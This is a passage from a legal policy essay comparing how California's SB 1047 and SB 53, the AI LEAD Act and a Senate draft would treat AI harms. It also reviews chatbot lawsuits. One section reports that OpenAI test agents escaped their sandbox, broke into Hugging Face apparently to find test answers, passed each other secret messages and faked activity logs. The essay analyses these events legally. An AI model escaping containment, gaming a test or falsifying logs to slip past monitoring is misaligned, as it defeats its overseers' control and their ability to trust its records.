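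The shield could also weaken a developer's reasons to invest in emergency controls. Suppose an unsupervised agent would cause $1.2 billion of criminal damage, but an automatic shutdown system would limit the damage to $900 million. The developer would be immune without the system but could owe $900 million with it. Few companies would deliberately let an attack continue for this reason, and one that did would probably lose the shield for acting intentionally or recklessly. A court would find it harder to detect the shield's effect on decisions made years earlier about how much to spend on shutdown systems.

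The type requirement makes matters worse, because a crime counts only if the model commits it without meaningful human intervention. If a hacker directed a model throughout an attack that caused $2 billion of damage, the harm would not count as critical, and the developer could be liable for negligence. If the model carried out the same attack by itself, the shield would apply, even though the developer is usually more to blame in that case because no human criminal shares the blame.

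### Whether lighter liability for the largest harms can be justified

Since states began to require safety plans, it has been harder to defend a shield on the grounds that it gives companies a reason to publish them, which also helps regulators and researchers. A legislature that can order disclosure does not need to offer immunity in exchange, and SB 3444 would have given companies immunity for publishing documents that California already required from the largest companies.

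Fear of mistaken verdicts is a more serious argument. After a disaster that kills thousands, a jury may decide that any safeguard the developer omitted was obviously necessary, even if a careful company would have omitted it too. A careful developer is not liable in negligence, but it may fear that a jury will wrongly find it careless. SB 3444 would protect that developer, but it would also protect careless ones, which the fear of mistaken verdicts does not justify. A presumption like the one in Colorado's original law fits the problem better, because a developer that had done the required work would be presumed to have been careful, and victims could still win by proving that it was not.

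It is also true that the threat of a lawsuit has limited effect on a company that could never pay for the worst outcomes. Suppose a company has assets *A* and its carelessness adds a probability *p* of a harm that costs *H*. The most it can expect to pay is

*p* × min(*H*, *A*),

which means the probability multiplied by either the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller. For a company with $100 billion in assets, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster creates $1 billion of expected harm but at most $100 million of expected liability. The company therefore has too little reason to prevent the disaster.

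But an expected liability of $100 million is still a strong reason to buy a $50 million safeguard, and the shield would remove that reason. The shield would also apply to harms that the company could easily pay for. If the same company faced a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion loss, its expected liability would be $10 million without the shield, equal to the full expected harm, and zero with it. Liability's weakness against the most extreme harms is a good reason to add audits and emergency powers, as the FRONTIER Act does, but not to remove liability for a harm just above $1 billion, or for 100 serious injuries that might cost a few hundred million dollars to compensate.

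Nuclear power offers the best precedent for capping liability for catastrophic harm. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what American reactor operators can owe after an accident, because private companies could not insure themselves against the worst cases. In return, operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool. Together, the insurance and the pool now provide more than $10 billion for victims. After the most serious accidents, operators must also give up some of their legal defenses, so victims do not have to prove negligence. A federal agency licenses every reactor before it operates.

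An AI law could copy that bargain by capping a developer's liability at a very high figure, requiring insurance, and making the developer pass a demanding inspection before release. Victims would be compensated more reliably than by a bankrupt company, and developers would know their maximum loss. Insurers would have trouble pricing the coverage without a record of AI catastrophes, although they had little record of reactor accidents in 1957 either. SB 3444 limited liability but did not require insurance, create a fund for victims or set up its own inspection. A developer could have met the bill's conditions by publishing two documents on a website, and if its carelessness had killed 100 people, their families might have received nothing from the company.

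## Which actual harms each definition would reach

California's legislators had no AI disaster to work from when they wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. By the end of 2026, there were real incidents, and some obvious hypothetical ones, to compare with the bills' definitions. For a fair comparison, this section treats SB 1047, SB 53, the AI LEAD Act and Senator Blackburn's draft as if all four had been in force and the developer and its model had been large enough for each to apply.

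### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could hack. Agents running on those models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said that the agents accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

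Nobody was hurt, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the financial harm as limited. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its systems, though other accounts don't mention this. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, which OpenAI had not agreed to provide at the time. Even a loss of $100 million would be a fifth of the minimum in SB 1047 and a tenth of the minimum in SB 53.

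The intrusion was therefore not a critical harm under SB 1047, but the bill would probably have required OpenAI to report it. Developers had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways. In the California Legislature's final text, these include a model acting on its own in ways a user did not request and a critical failure of technical controls, neither of which requires an injury. OpenAI could have argued that the escape revealed an existing risk without increasing it. A court might have rejected that argument because it would exempt most escapes.

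SB 1047's ban on using dangerous models would have been harder to apply, because it exempted use exclusively for training or "reasonable evaluation". The state would have had to argue that testing hacking skills in an insecure environment was not reasonable. But the bill's duty to take reasonable care before training began had no such exemption. If OpenAI had breached that duty and data had been stolen as a result, the state could have sought a penalty however small the loss. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident in several ways. The bill's text mostly supports him, though he has an obvious interest in making that claim.

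SB 53 was in force, but the state decided that it did not require a report of the hack. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and only if the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

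KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the exclusion for evaluations as covering OpenAI's test. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits its wording better. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, not deception or an attack on another company. In July, Arnold and Llerena doubted that the agents had deceived anyone, because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, two weeks after Snow testified, outside investigators reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Given that evidence, the hardest condition to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk, and a state official could reasonably decide it either way.

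Legislators had chosen to leave this gap. The California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists an amendment that narrowed some categories of reportable incidents to those that "actually result in harm". After the intrusion, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

SB 53 did cover the risk that the agents could have done far worse. The law lists a model's escape from its developer's control as one of the dangers, and it requires a large developer's published framework to address catastrophic risks from internal use. If OpenAI had broken its own framework during the test, the state could have sought a penalty without proving that anyone suffered a loss.

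Foreseeability would probably not be the main obstacle to a claim under the AI LEAD Act. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November under other laws, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. But the complaint alleges carelessness in running an experiment, whereas the Act concerns product design and warnings. At least one of the models was unreleased, and OpenAI had turned off safety filters that its public models have. Hugging Face might also be unable to sue in its own name, because the Act lists only individuals and attorneys general.

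Title I of Blackburn's draft protects chatbot users, and Hugging Face was not using a chatbot. Title VII, on product liability, would raise much the same questions as the AI LEAD Act. The evaluation program in Title VI would study loss of control but would not compensate the victim.

### A software flaw fixed in time

Suppose security researchers use AI models to find two critical flaws in software that runs most of the world's websites. The software's developers release emergency fixes, and some organizations take their sites offline for a day to install them. Nobody reports mass exploitation.

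None of the four texts would make an AI developer responsible for this. The models help find mistakes in other people's software, and the researchers report them. A website that lost a day's advertising revenue could not easily show that a defect in a model caused the loss.

The two bills would differ in coverage if the fixes came too late. A criminal gang, for example, might use a model to write an attack that exploited the flaws and shut down water and hospital systems across California, causing $2 billion of damage. SB 1047 would cover this if the model gave the gang "precise instructions", because its category for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure includes attacks that people carry out. SB 53 would not, because it counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision. If an unsupervised agent carried out the same attack, both would apply.

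Under the AI LEAD Act, people who lost money or missed treatment could sue, but would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have refused to help the gang. That may be hard when the same skill helps defenders. A filter that blocked all work on serious software flaws would also have stopped the researchers who found these flaws.

### A death after chatbot conversations

Suppose an adult dies by suicide after a chatbot encouraged the plan over months of conversations. Families have sued OpenAI in California in similar cases, and MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) lists wrongful death and assisted suicide among the claims.

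If a chatbot encouraged one person's suicide, SB 1047 would not cover the death, because one death is not mass casualties. The type of harm might otherwise qualify, assuming a court would attribute intent to a chatbot. The bill's category for crimes by lightly supervised models includes any Penal Code crime that requires intent, and deliberately encouraging someone's suicide is a crime in California.

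SB 53 excludes the death because the law requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and because encouraging suicide is not among the crimes it lists. Even 60 such deaths in one day might therefore not qualify, unless a court classed the chatbot's conduct as murder. The family's lawyer could argue that the conversations were a "loss of control of a frontier model causing death", which, if accepted, would at least make the incident reportable. SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, but a chatbot that gives bad answers while its developer can still switch it off is a weak example.

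The broad proposals fit this case best. The AI LEAD Act and Title VII of Blackburn's draft both cover death and let the family sue. Title I also applies because the victim was a user.

### Small thefts that add up to a billion dollars

An unsupervised agent might steal $1.2 billion by using false bills to take $25 each from 48 million people. Few victims would report the loss, and some would never notice it. Human swindlers rarely work on this scale because each victim takes time. An agent can write millions of personal letters at little cost, so stealing a billion dollars through small thefts is more plausible than it used to be.

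SB 53 covers theft "by false pretense", which includes fraud, but the loss must arise from a "single incident". A court could group the thefts in several ways:

- by campaign, which gives one incident of $1.2 billion;
- by the bank through which the money passed, which might give 40 incidents of $30 million;
- by victim, which gives 48 million incidents of $25.

Only the first would count. Insurance lawyers have argued for decades over whether related losses are one event or several, because many policies set a limit for each "occurrence". After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center claimed that two planes meant two occurrences and therefore twice the limit. One jury found a single occurrence for most of the insurers before it, whose policy form defined the term. Another jury found two occurrences for insurers without that definition. American courts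 often ask whether the losses had one underlying cause. Under that test, one agent carrying out one plan would probably be a single incident. The answer would be much less clear if a flaw in a model led thousands of separately operated agents to defraud people.

The Hugging Face case raises the same problem. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agent also got into four other services. If each of the five victims had lost $250 million, the total would exceed $1 billion only if the five intrusions were counted together.

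SB 1047's category for lightly supervised models covers damage from a model "engaging in conduct", which can last for months, and the bill does not contain the phrase "single incident". A developer could argue that the legislature must have meant to treat this category differently from the one for cyberattacks, because only the latter expressly includes a "series". The state would have the better argument. I think no court would need the word "series" to see a billing fraud as one course of conduct.

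Under the AI LEAD Act, each victim has a claim for $25 and can join a class action, and the combined losses do not have to reach a threshold. Title VII of Blackburn's draft would probably work the same way, but Title I would not help strangers who merely received the bills.

The single-incident rule sensibly keeps a law about catastrophes from becoming a general consumer law. Without it, losses from years of unrelated frauds involving a popular model might pass $1 billion. But a drafter could exclude unrelated frauds and still cover the false bills by counting all losses from "the same or substantially related conduct".

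### Forty-nine injured swimmers

Suppose an AI agent that manages a swimming center ignores its instructions and mixes the wrong chemicals, and the gas puts 49 people in the hospital with serious lung injuries. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 victims, so it would cover this incident if there were two more.

The developer would still have to report the accident to the state within 15 days if it counted as a loss of control, because a single bodily injury is enough to make a loss of control reportable. If the agent had followed its instructions and misread a sensor, the developer could say that it never lost control of the model and had nothing to report, even though the injuries would be the same.

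SB 1047 might go further than SB 53 in this case, because it does not say how many casualties make "mass casualties", and the word "casualties" ordinarily includes the injured. Emergency planners often use the term "mass casualties" for an event that overwhelms local medical services. Forty-nine people with lung injuries could overwhelm the only hospital in a rural county, but probably not the hospitals of Los Angeles. The state would also have to show that the agent's conduct would have been a crime involving at least gross negligence if a human had done it, or rely on the bill's catch-all category.

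Each swimmer could bring a claim for physical injury under the AI LEAD Act or Title VII. Title I would not apply, because the swimmers were not using a chatbot.

| Event | SB 1047 | SB 53 | AI LEAD Act | Blackburn draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Not a critical harm; probably reportable as autonomous behavior or a failure of controls | Not reportable, according to the state, though the deception category is arguable | Doubtful, because the claim concerns a test and not a product's design | Title I: no. Title VII: doubtful |
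| Software flaws fixed in time | No harm caused by a model | No harm caused by a model | No defect that caused an injury | No |
| One chatbot user's death | No: not "mass casualties" | No: one death, and not a listed crime | Yes: death | Yes: the victim was a user |
| $1.2 billion taken in small sums | Probably: "conduct" causing over $500 million of damage | Only if the campaign is a "single incident" | Yes: financial injury | Title I: no. Title VII: probably |
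| 49 people seriously injured | Possibly: "mass casualties" has no number | Not a catastrophe; reportable if there was a "loss of control" | Yes: physical injury | Title I: no. Title VII: yes |

### Lost property and lost income

Whether an incident meets a dollar threshold depends on which losses count toward it. SB 53 counts "damage to, or loss of, property" and defines property as tangible or intangible. Money in a bank account and records that an attacker destroys should both qualify. Copied data is harder to classify, since Hugging Face's customers still had their datasets after the agents accessed them.

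A definition limited to property damage may not cover lost income. Suppose a cyberattack destroys hospital records that cost $300 million to restore and forces hospitals to cancel $800 million worth of operations, for a total loss of $1.1 billion. A court could decide that only the $300 million is damage to property, because the hospitals never owned the income they expected to earn. SB 1047's category for cyberattacks refers simply to "damage", so the state could have argued for the full amount. The AI LEAD Act lists both property damage and financial injury, so the question does not arise.

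Falling share prices do not count under SB 53. A section near the end of AGORA's copy of SB 53 (2025) excludes any loss in the value of equity, although the definition of catastrophic risk does not mention share prices.

Inflation will also gradually extend SB 53 to smaller losses, because its $1 billion threshold is fixed. SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts every year. At 3 percent inflation, $1 billion in 20 years would be worth about $554 million in today's money, while the casualty threshold would be unchanged.

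### How much help is "material"

Neither California text defines how much a model must contribute before its help becomes material. The example of the software flaws suggests one way to measure this. Suppose a skilled criminal would have needed ten days to write an attack without a model but needed only three hours with one. If most websites installed the fix within four days, the attack could succeed only with the model's help. If websites took a month, the criminal would have succeeded anyway, and the model mostly saved time. Whether the same help is material could therefore depend on how quickly websites install the fix.

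Another difference is that SB 1047 requires the model to cause or materially enable the harm, while SB 53 requires the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model to materially contribute to it. SB 53's wording fits the Hugging Face case well because a developer uses a model when testing it, even if no customer ever does. This is one reason the state's problem in that case was the lack of serious harm, not that the models were internal.

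A claimant under the AI LEAD Act would need to prove proximate cause. Judges have long applied that test and have more practice with it than with deciding what is material, but they have seldom applied it to advice from an AI model.

### Information that anyone can find

California's SB 1047 and SB 53 both exclude harm from information that is available elsewhere, on the reasoning that a developer should not be held responsible for what people could have learned without its model. SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from a source other than a covered model, while SB 53 excludes information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model.

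SB 53's exclusion does not require that an ordinary person could find the information, so an obscure paper in a specialist journal might be enough. Under SB 1047, a court would have to consider whether an ordinary person could reasonably have obtained the information. SB 53's exclusion is narrower in another respect. If a smaller model from another company gives the same answer, a developer could cite this under SB 1047, because the smaller model would not be a covered one, but not under SB 53, because the smaller model is still a foundation model.

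The phrase "substantially similar form" matters when the facts are public but scattered. A warning about a software flaw lists the unsafe versions but is not a working attack program. If a model turned the warning into such a program, the developer would have trouble claiming the exclusion. The same would be true if a model combined 40 papers into instructions for making a pathogen.

The exclusions also cover only information that a model outputs. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network through a publicly known flaw does more than supply information, so its developer could not rely on them. In the chatbot case, the family's complaint would be about months of encouragement, even if the suicide method was public information. The AI LEAD Act has no comparable exclusion, but a court could still consider public availability when deciding whether the chatbot caused the death.

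### What incident databases record

Several organizations collect reports of harm from AI, and each counts differently. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, collects news articles and other reports that people submit. Its editors decide whether each report describes an actual harm or near harm, and they group reports about the same event. The database had passed 1,000 incidents by 2025. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents for 2024, 56 percent more than for 2023. MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes its cases from the database and uses a language model to sort them by cause, type of risk and severity, so the tracker and the database are not independent sources.

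The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, uses software to find news articles about AI and group them into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. A serious software flaw that developers fix before anyone exploits it would fit best as a hazard. The OECD's software finds more events than volunteers do, but its total depends on how much journalists write about AI.

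The number of entries in the AI Incident Database is a poor measure of deaths, since an entry can have one victim or hundreds. Its fatal cases include a pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people after an automated system repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. Each crash killed far more than 50 people, but the system was ordinary flight-control software, so no statute about frontier models would have applied.

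The database also includes a case in which small losses added up to more than a billion dollars. Australia's "Robodebt" program automatically averaged people's incomes to claim about A$1.7 billion (over US$1 billion) in welfare debts that they did not owe. It affected more than 400,000 people, at roughly A$4,000 each, although the government collected only part of the money. Robodebt did not use a frontier model either, and officials had chosen the method. These cases show that automated systems can cause harm on the scale of the thresholds, but they are poor evidence of how often large AI models will do so.

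Harm that leaves no public trace is missing from all three collections. Newspapers seldom cover a person who loses $25 to a false bill, or a family that never learns what a relative discussed with a chatbot. Companies also keep incidents to themselves. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, after disclosing 27 to the public. If that is right, a database built from public reports could have found at most about a third of them. Other companies may have unreported cases too, since OpenAI's spokesperson said that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

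Small harms probably go unreported more often than large ones. Nobody would overlook an AI-enabled attack that killed 500 people, although investigators might not discover that a model had helped. The databases are therefore better evidence that frontier models have caused few or no catastrophes than of how common everyday harms are.

### Why an empty record proves little

Supporters of a narrow duty can reasonably argue that it matters even though nothing has yet met their definitions of catastrophe. The duty covers the risk of a catastrophe, and a developer can create a serious risk for years before anything happens. Nuclear regulators are similarly useful in countries where no reactor has melted down.

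The short history of large AI models makes the answer stronger. If catastrophes occur at a constant average rate of *r* per year, the probability of seeing none in *t* years is

*e*^(−*rt*).

The public has used chatbots based on large models for about four years. If the true rate were one catastrophe every two years, the chance of having seen none by now would still be about 1 in 7. At one every ten years, it would be 67 percent. Four years without a catastrophe therefore can't rule out a danger large enough that almost anyone would want a law against it. The models have also changed so much that their record in 2023 is weak evidence about 2027. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model in August after finding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself.

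The same calculation is also consistent with a rate of one catastrophe in a thousand years, so supporters need other evidence that the risk is high enough to justify the duty. The best available evidence comes from capability tests and near misses. The Hugging Face intrusion is useful evidence because it showed that agents could escape from a leading developer and attack an outside company for days. The victim was a model-sharing platform, but agents with a different goal could have attacked a hospital.

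That is a reason to define reportable incidents much more broadly than catastrophes. Arnold and Llerena propose that a light obligation such as reporting should cover unexpected behavior, dangerous capabilities and security failures before they injure anyone, while legislators keep narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these are a poor substitute for reports of what their agents did. The state learned of the Hugging Face intrusion only because the two companies chose to disclose it.

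## Whether existing law already covers everyday harms

A narrow duty leaves everyday harms to whatever law already applies. When critics attacked Anthropic's draft bill, the company answered that injured people could still sue under state law. EPIC, which favors a broad duty for chatbots, also argues that "No law has an AI exemption." Since 2024, families and state attorneys general have tried to prove in court that existing law covers these harms, mostly in cases about chatbots. Judges have let some claims proceed, but the law is much less clear for people who lose money, suffer distress without a physical injury, or never used the product that harmed them.

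### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024, after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters and real people. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. In ruling on such a request, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether she could win by proving them.

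In May 2025, Conway let most of the case go ahead. Florida law does not usually make anyone responsible for another person's suicide unless they have custody of that person, as a hospital does of a patient. Garcia conceded that the company had no physical control over Sewell. Conway relied instead on a broader rule from a 1992 case about a buried power cable. Under that rule, people owe a duty whenever their activity creates a general, foreseeable risk to others that they can control. She found that releasing the app to the public could create such a risk. On this reasoning, Florida's ordinary negligence law already imposes something close to a broad duty, at least for physical harm to users.

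Conway also let Garcia proceed with her claims for product liability, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. She allowed claims against Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product and knowingly helped the company distribute it. She rejected Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the chatbots had addressed Garcia's son and not Garcia herself.

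The company had also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words because users had a right to receive them. Conway agreed that the company could raise its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" so early in the case that the output was speech. The company could have raised the argument again once both sides had produced evidence.

That never happened, because the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The parties had 90 days to finalize the agreement or ask to reopen the case. The defendants settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas at about the same time, and ABC17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available.

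The settlement ended the case before a jury could hear it or an appeals court could review Conway's ruling. Other judges may find the ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope", though he also worried that a flood of such suits could destroy the AI industry. Early rulings matter even if the defendant would eventually win because, as Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) points out, a company that fails to get a case dismissed may have to hand over its internal tests and design records long before trial.

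### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If true, this would help them show that a safer design was available, because OpenAI would already have built much of it.

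In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied causing the death. It said that Raine had misused ChatGPT by getting around its safety measures, that the company's terms did not allow minors to use the chatbot without a parent's consent, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It also invoked Section 230.

Under product law, manufacturers are generally expected to plan for misuse they can foresee, which weakens the misuse defense. A company that knows teenagers evade its safeguards by claiming to be writing fiction would struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable. The terms of use may not help OpenAI much either, since minors can usually cancel contracts. The repeated referrals to help are better evidence for OpenAI because they suggest it took some care, although a jury might ask why the conversations continued after so many referrals.

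No court has settled these questions in the Raines' case. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) combined the case with 11 other suits against OpenAI, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The order also paused further challenges to the complaints until a new judge took over. In August that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The group had grown to 33 suits by December, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports.

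Lawyers for several of the families suing OpenAI told the court that suits over chatbot harms were a new field with a "paucity of appellate authority". They were arguing for the cases to be coordinated, but the remark also weakens the claim that existing law already covers these harms. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families in late 2026 as still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

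### State attorneys general and consumer protection

Public officials can bring their own cases without waiting for the families' cases. Every state has a consumer-protection statute that prohibits deceptive business practices, and most also prohibit unfair ones. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to use its statute against OpenAI. It also sued for negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, a doctrine for conduct that harms the public at large (PPC Land, 2026). The state has asked the court to find that OpenAI breached a duty of care to Florida consumers, so it is trying to establish a broad duty without a new statute. In September it asked for a temporary injunction, according to Digital Policy Alert.

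Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not, citing encouragement of suicide, dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice. They also object to how OpenAI collects children's data. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which suggests that at least one attorney general thinks existing law extends beyond chatbot conversations.

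The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Such a restriction would be an ambitious use of laws that officials more often apply to false advertising, and a judge may doubt that it has enough to do with protecting consumers. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

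Under these statutes, the state may not have to prove that the chatbot caused any particular death, but a deception claim depends on what the company told its customers. Suppose two companies sell equally dangerous chatbots. One advertises its product as safe for teenagers, while the other admits that it never tested the product on them. The first company has probably broken the law against deception, but the second may not have. The state would have to argue that the second company's conduct was unfair, a standard that gives a judge more discretion.

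The size of the penalties is also uncertain because it depends on how a court counts violations. Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The maximum would be $100 million if a court counted each of 10,000 misled users as a violation, but only $10,000 if it counted one misleading advertisement as a single violation. Civil penalties go to the state unless a statute or settlement directs them to victims.

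### Whether software is a product

The families' strict liability claims depend on whether a chatbot is a product. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and information as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected claims by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The court held that the book's advice, unlike its paper and binding, was not a product, and that the publisher had no duty to check that the advice was correct.

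Suppose a chatbot tells a hiker that a poisonous mushroom is edible. The developer would compare the answer to an encyclopedia entry. The hiker's lawyer would focus on the app's design rather than its advice, arguing that the app was defective because it identified mushrooms from blurry photographs and gave no warning. Judge Anne Conway drew this distinction in Garcia v. Character Technologies. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks and its humanlike mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

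Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* presents the ruling as part of a wider change. Judges increasingly ask whether a particular feature works like an ordinary product component, so a claimant no longer has to prove that software in general is a product. This helps claimants in cases about missing safeguards, but less so when the feature is hard to separate from the model's words, as when a developer trains a model to be agreeable and the model then agrees with a user's plan to stop taking heart medication.

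### Section 230

Section 230 says that an online service may not be treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It protects a social network from a defamation suit over a user's post. The rule is harder to apply to chatbots because it is difficult to decide who provided the information.

If a chatbot searches the web and quotes a stranger's post recommending a dangerous mixture of cleaning products, the developer can plausibly claim protection under Section 230. The claim is much weaker if the model writes its own recipe for the mixture, because Section 230 does not protect a company that helped create the content. Developers can reply that a model only recombines what other people wrote. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court argument in 2023 that the law would not cover AI-generated text, but remarks at oral argument are not binding. Conway's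 ruling did not resolve the question, and OpenAI has raised the defense against the Raines.

A claim about a missing safeguard may avoid Section 230 because it does not treat the company as the speaker of anything. But a court might reject that argument if the safeguard's only purpose were to stop the chatbot from repeating other people's posts. Congress could remove much of the uncertainty without creating a broad duty, by enacting one sentence stating that Section 230 does not apply to text a company's own model generates.

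### Crimes that users commit

American law does not usually require people to prevent crimes by others, and the exceptions mostly involve special relationships. In 1976, for example, California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. Courts have not decided whether a company that runs a chatbot is in a similar position.

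A widow's suit against OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University raises the question of whether existing law already covers everyday harms from AI models. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She answered in October that the First Amendment did not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

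OpenAI's reply is stronger against a claim that it should have called the police than against a claim about the chatbot's design. A developer can foresee that some users will plan attacks without knowing about a particular gunman, just as a carmaker can foresee crashes without knowing which drivers will have them. The widow would still have to show that a careful developer could have recognized the danger in these conversations. A question about when a campus building is busiest looks innocent by itself, and it would be intolerable for a chatbot to report everyone who asks it.

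Another case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His family's suit alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. A court has allowed the suit to continue, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling shows that a suit can proceed even when a user did the killing, though the family may still lose.

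### Distress without a physical injury

Judges have long been wary of negligence claims for distress alone, because distress is common and easy to exaggerate. Florida usually requires a physical impact or physical symptoms. California law is less strict when the defendant harmed the person directly, but the distress must be serious and the defendant must have owed that person a duty.

A man could lose his job and his marriage after his chatbot spends three months agreeing that his neighbors are poisoning him. If he were never physically hurt, his negligence claim would probably fail in Florida. If he broke his arm in a car crash while fleeing from the neighbors, he would have a much more ordinary claim, although the chatbot's faults would be the same.

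Some people are already suing over psychological injuries. Paul Hebert filed a complaint in San Francisco in May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT caused documented psychological harm and that OpenAI did not respond to four suicide notifications, according to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*. His case may help show how far California law covers such injuries. A broad statute that expressly covered psychological harm, as the AI LEAD Act does, would most help people like the man in the example.

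### Financial losses that nobody has to repay

Suppose an AI agent crashes a payment company's computers, and a café loses $6,000 in sales because it cannot take cards for two days. A court would probably reject a negligence claim by the café against the agent's developer, even if the developer had been very careless, because the café suffered no property damage or injuries to its staff and has no contract with the developer.

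California's highest court applied this rule in 2019, after a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes for months and local businesses lost customers. The court held that the gas company owed the businesses no duty in negligence to prevent purely financial losses. It worried that liability would have no sensible limit, since the businesses' suppliers had also lost money, as had the suppliers' own suppliers.

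That worry is at least as serious for AI models, which can disrupt thousands of businesses at once. It is a reason for caution about covering every financial loss, but it also means that ordinary law plainly fails to cover many everyday harms. A legislature could choose a rule between covering all such losses and covering none. For example, it could let businesses recover losses caused by an agent's unauthorized access to a computer system they use directly. The café might then recover its lost sales, but its bread supplier would not.

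### How legal uncertainty reduces what a developer expects to pay

Unsettled law can weaken a developer's incentives even where courts would eventually rule for the victim. Suppose a family has a $3 million claim that depends on winning three disputed points: that the chatbot is a product, that Section 230 does not apply, and that the chatbot caused the death. If the family has a 70 percent chance on each, and the three are independent, its overall chance is

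0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34 percent.

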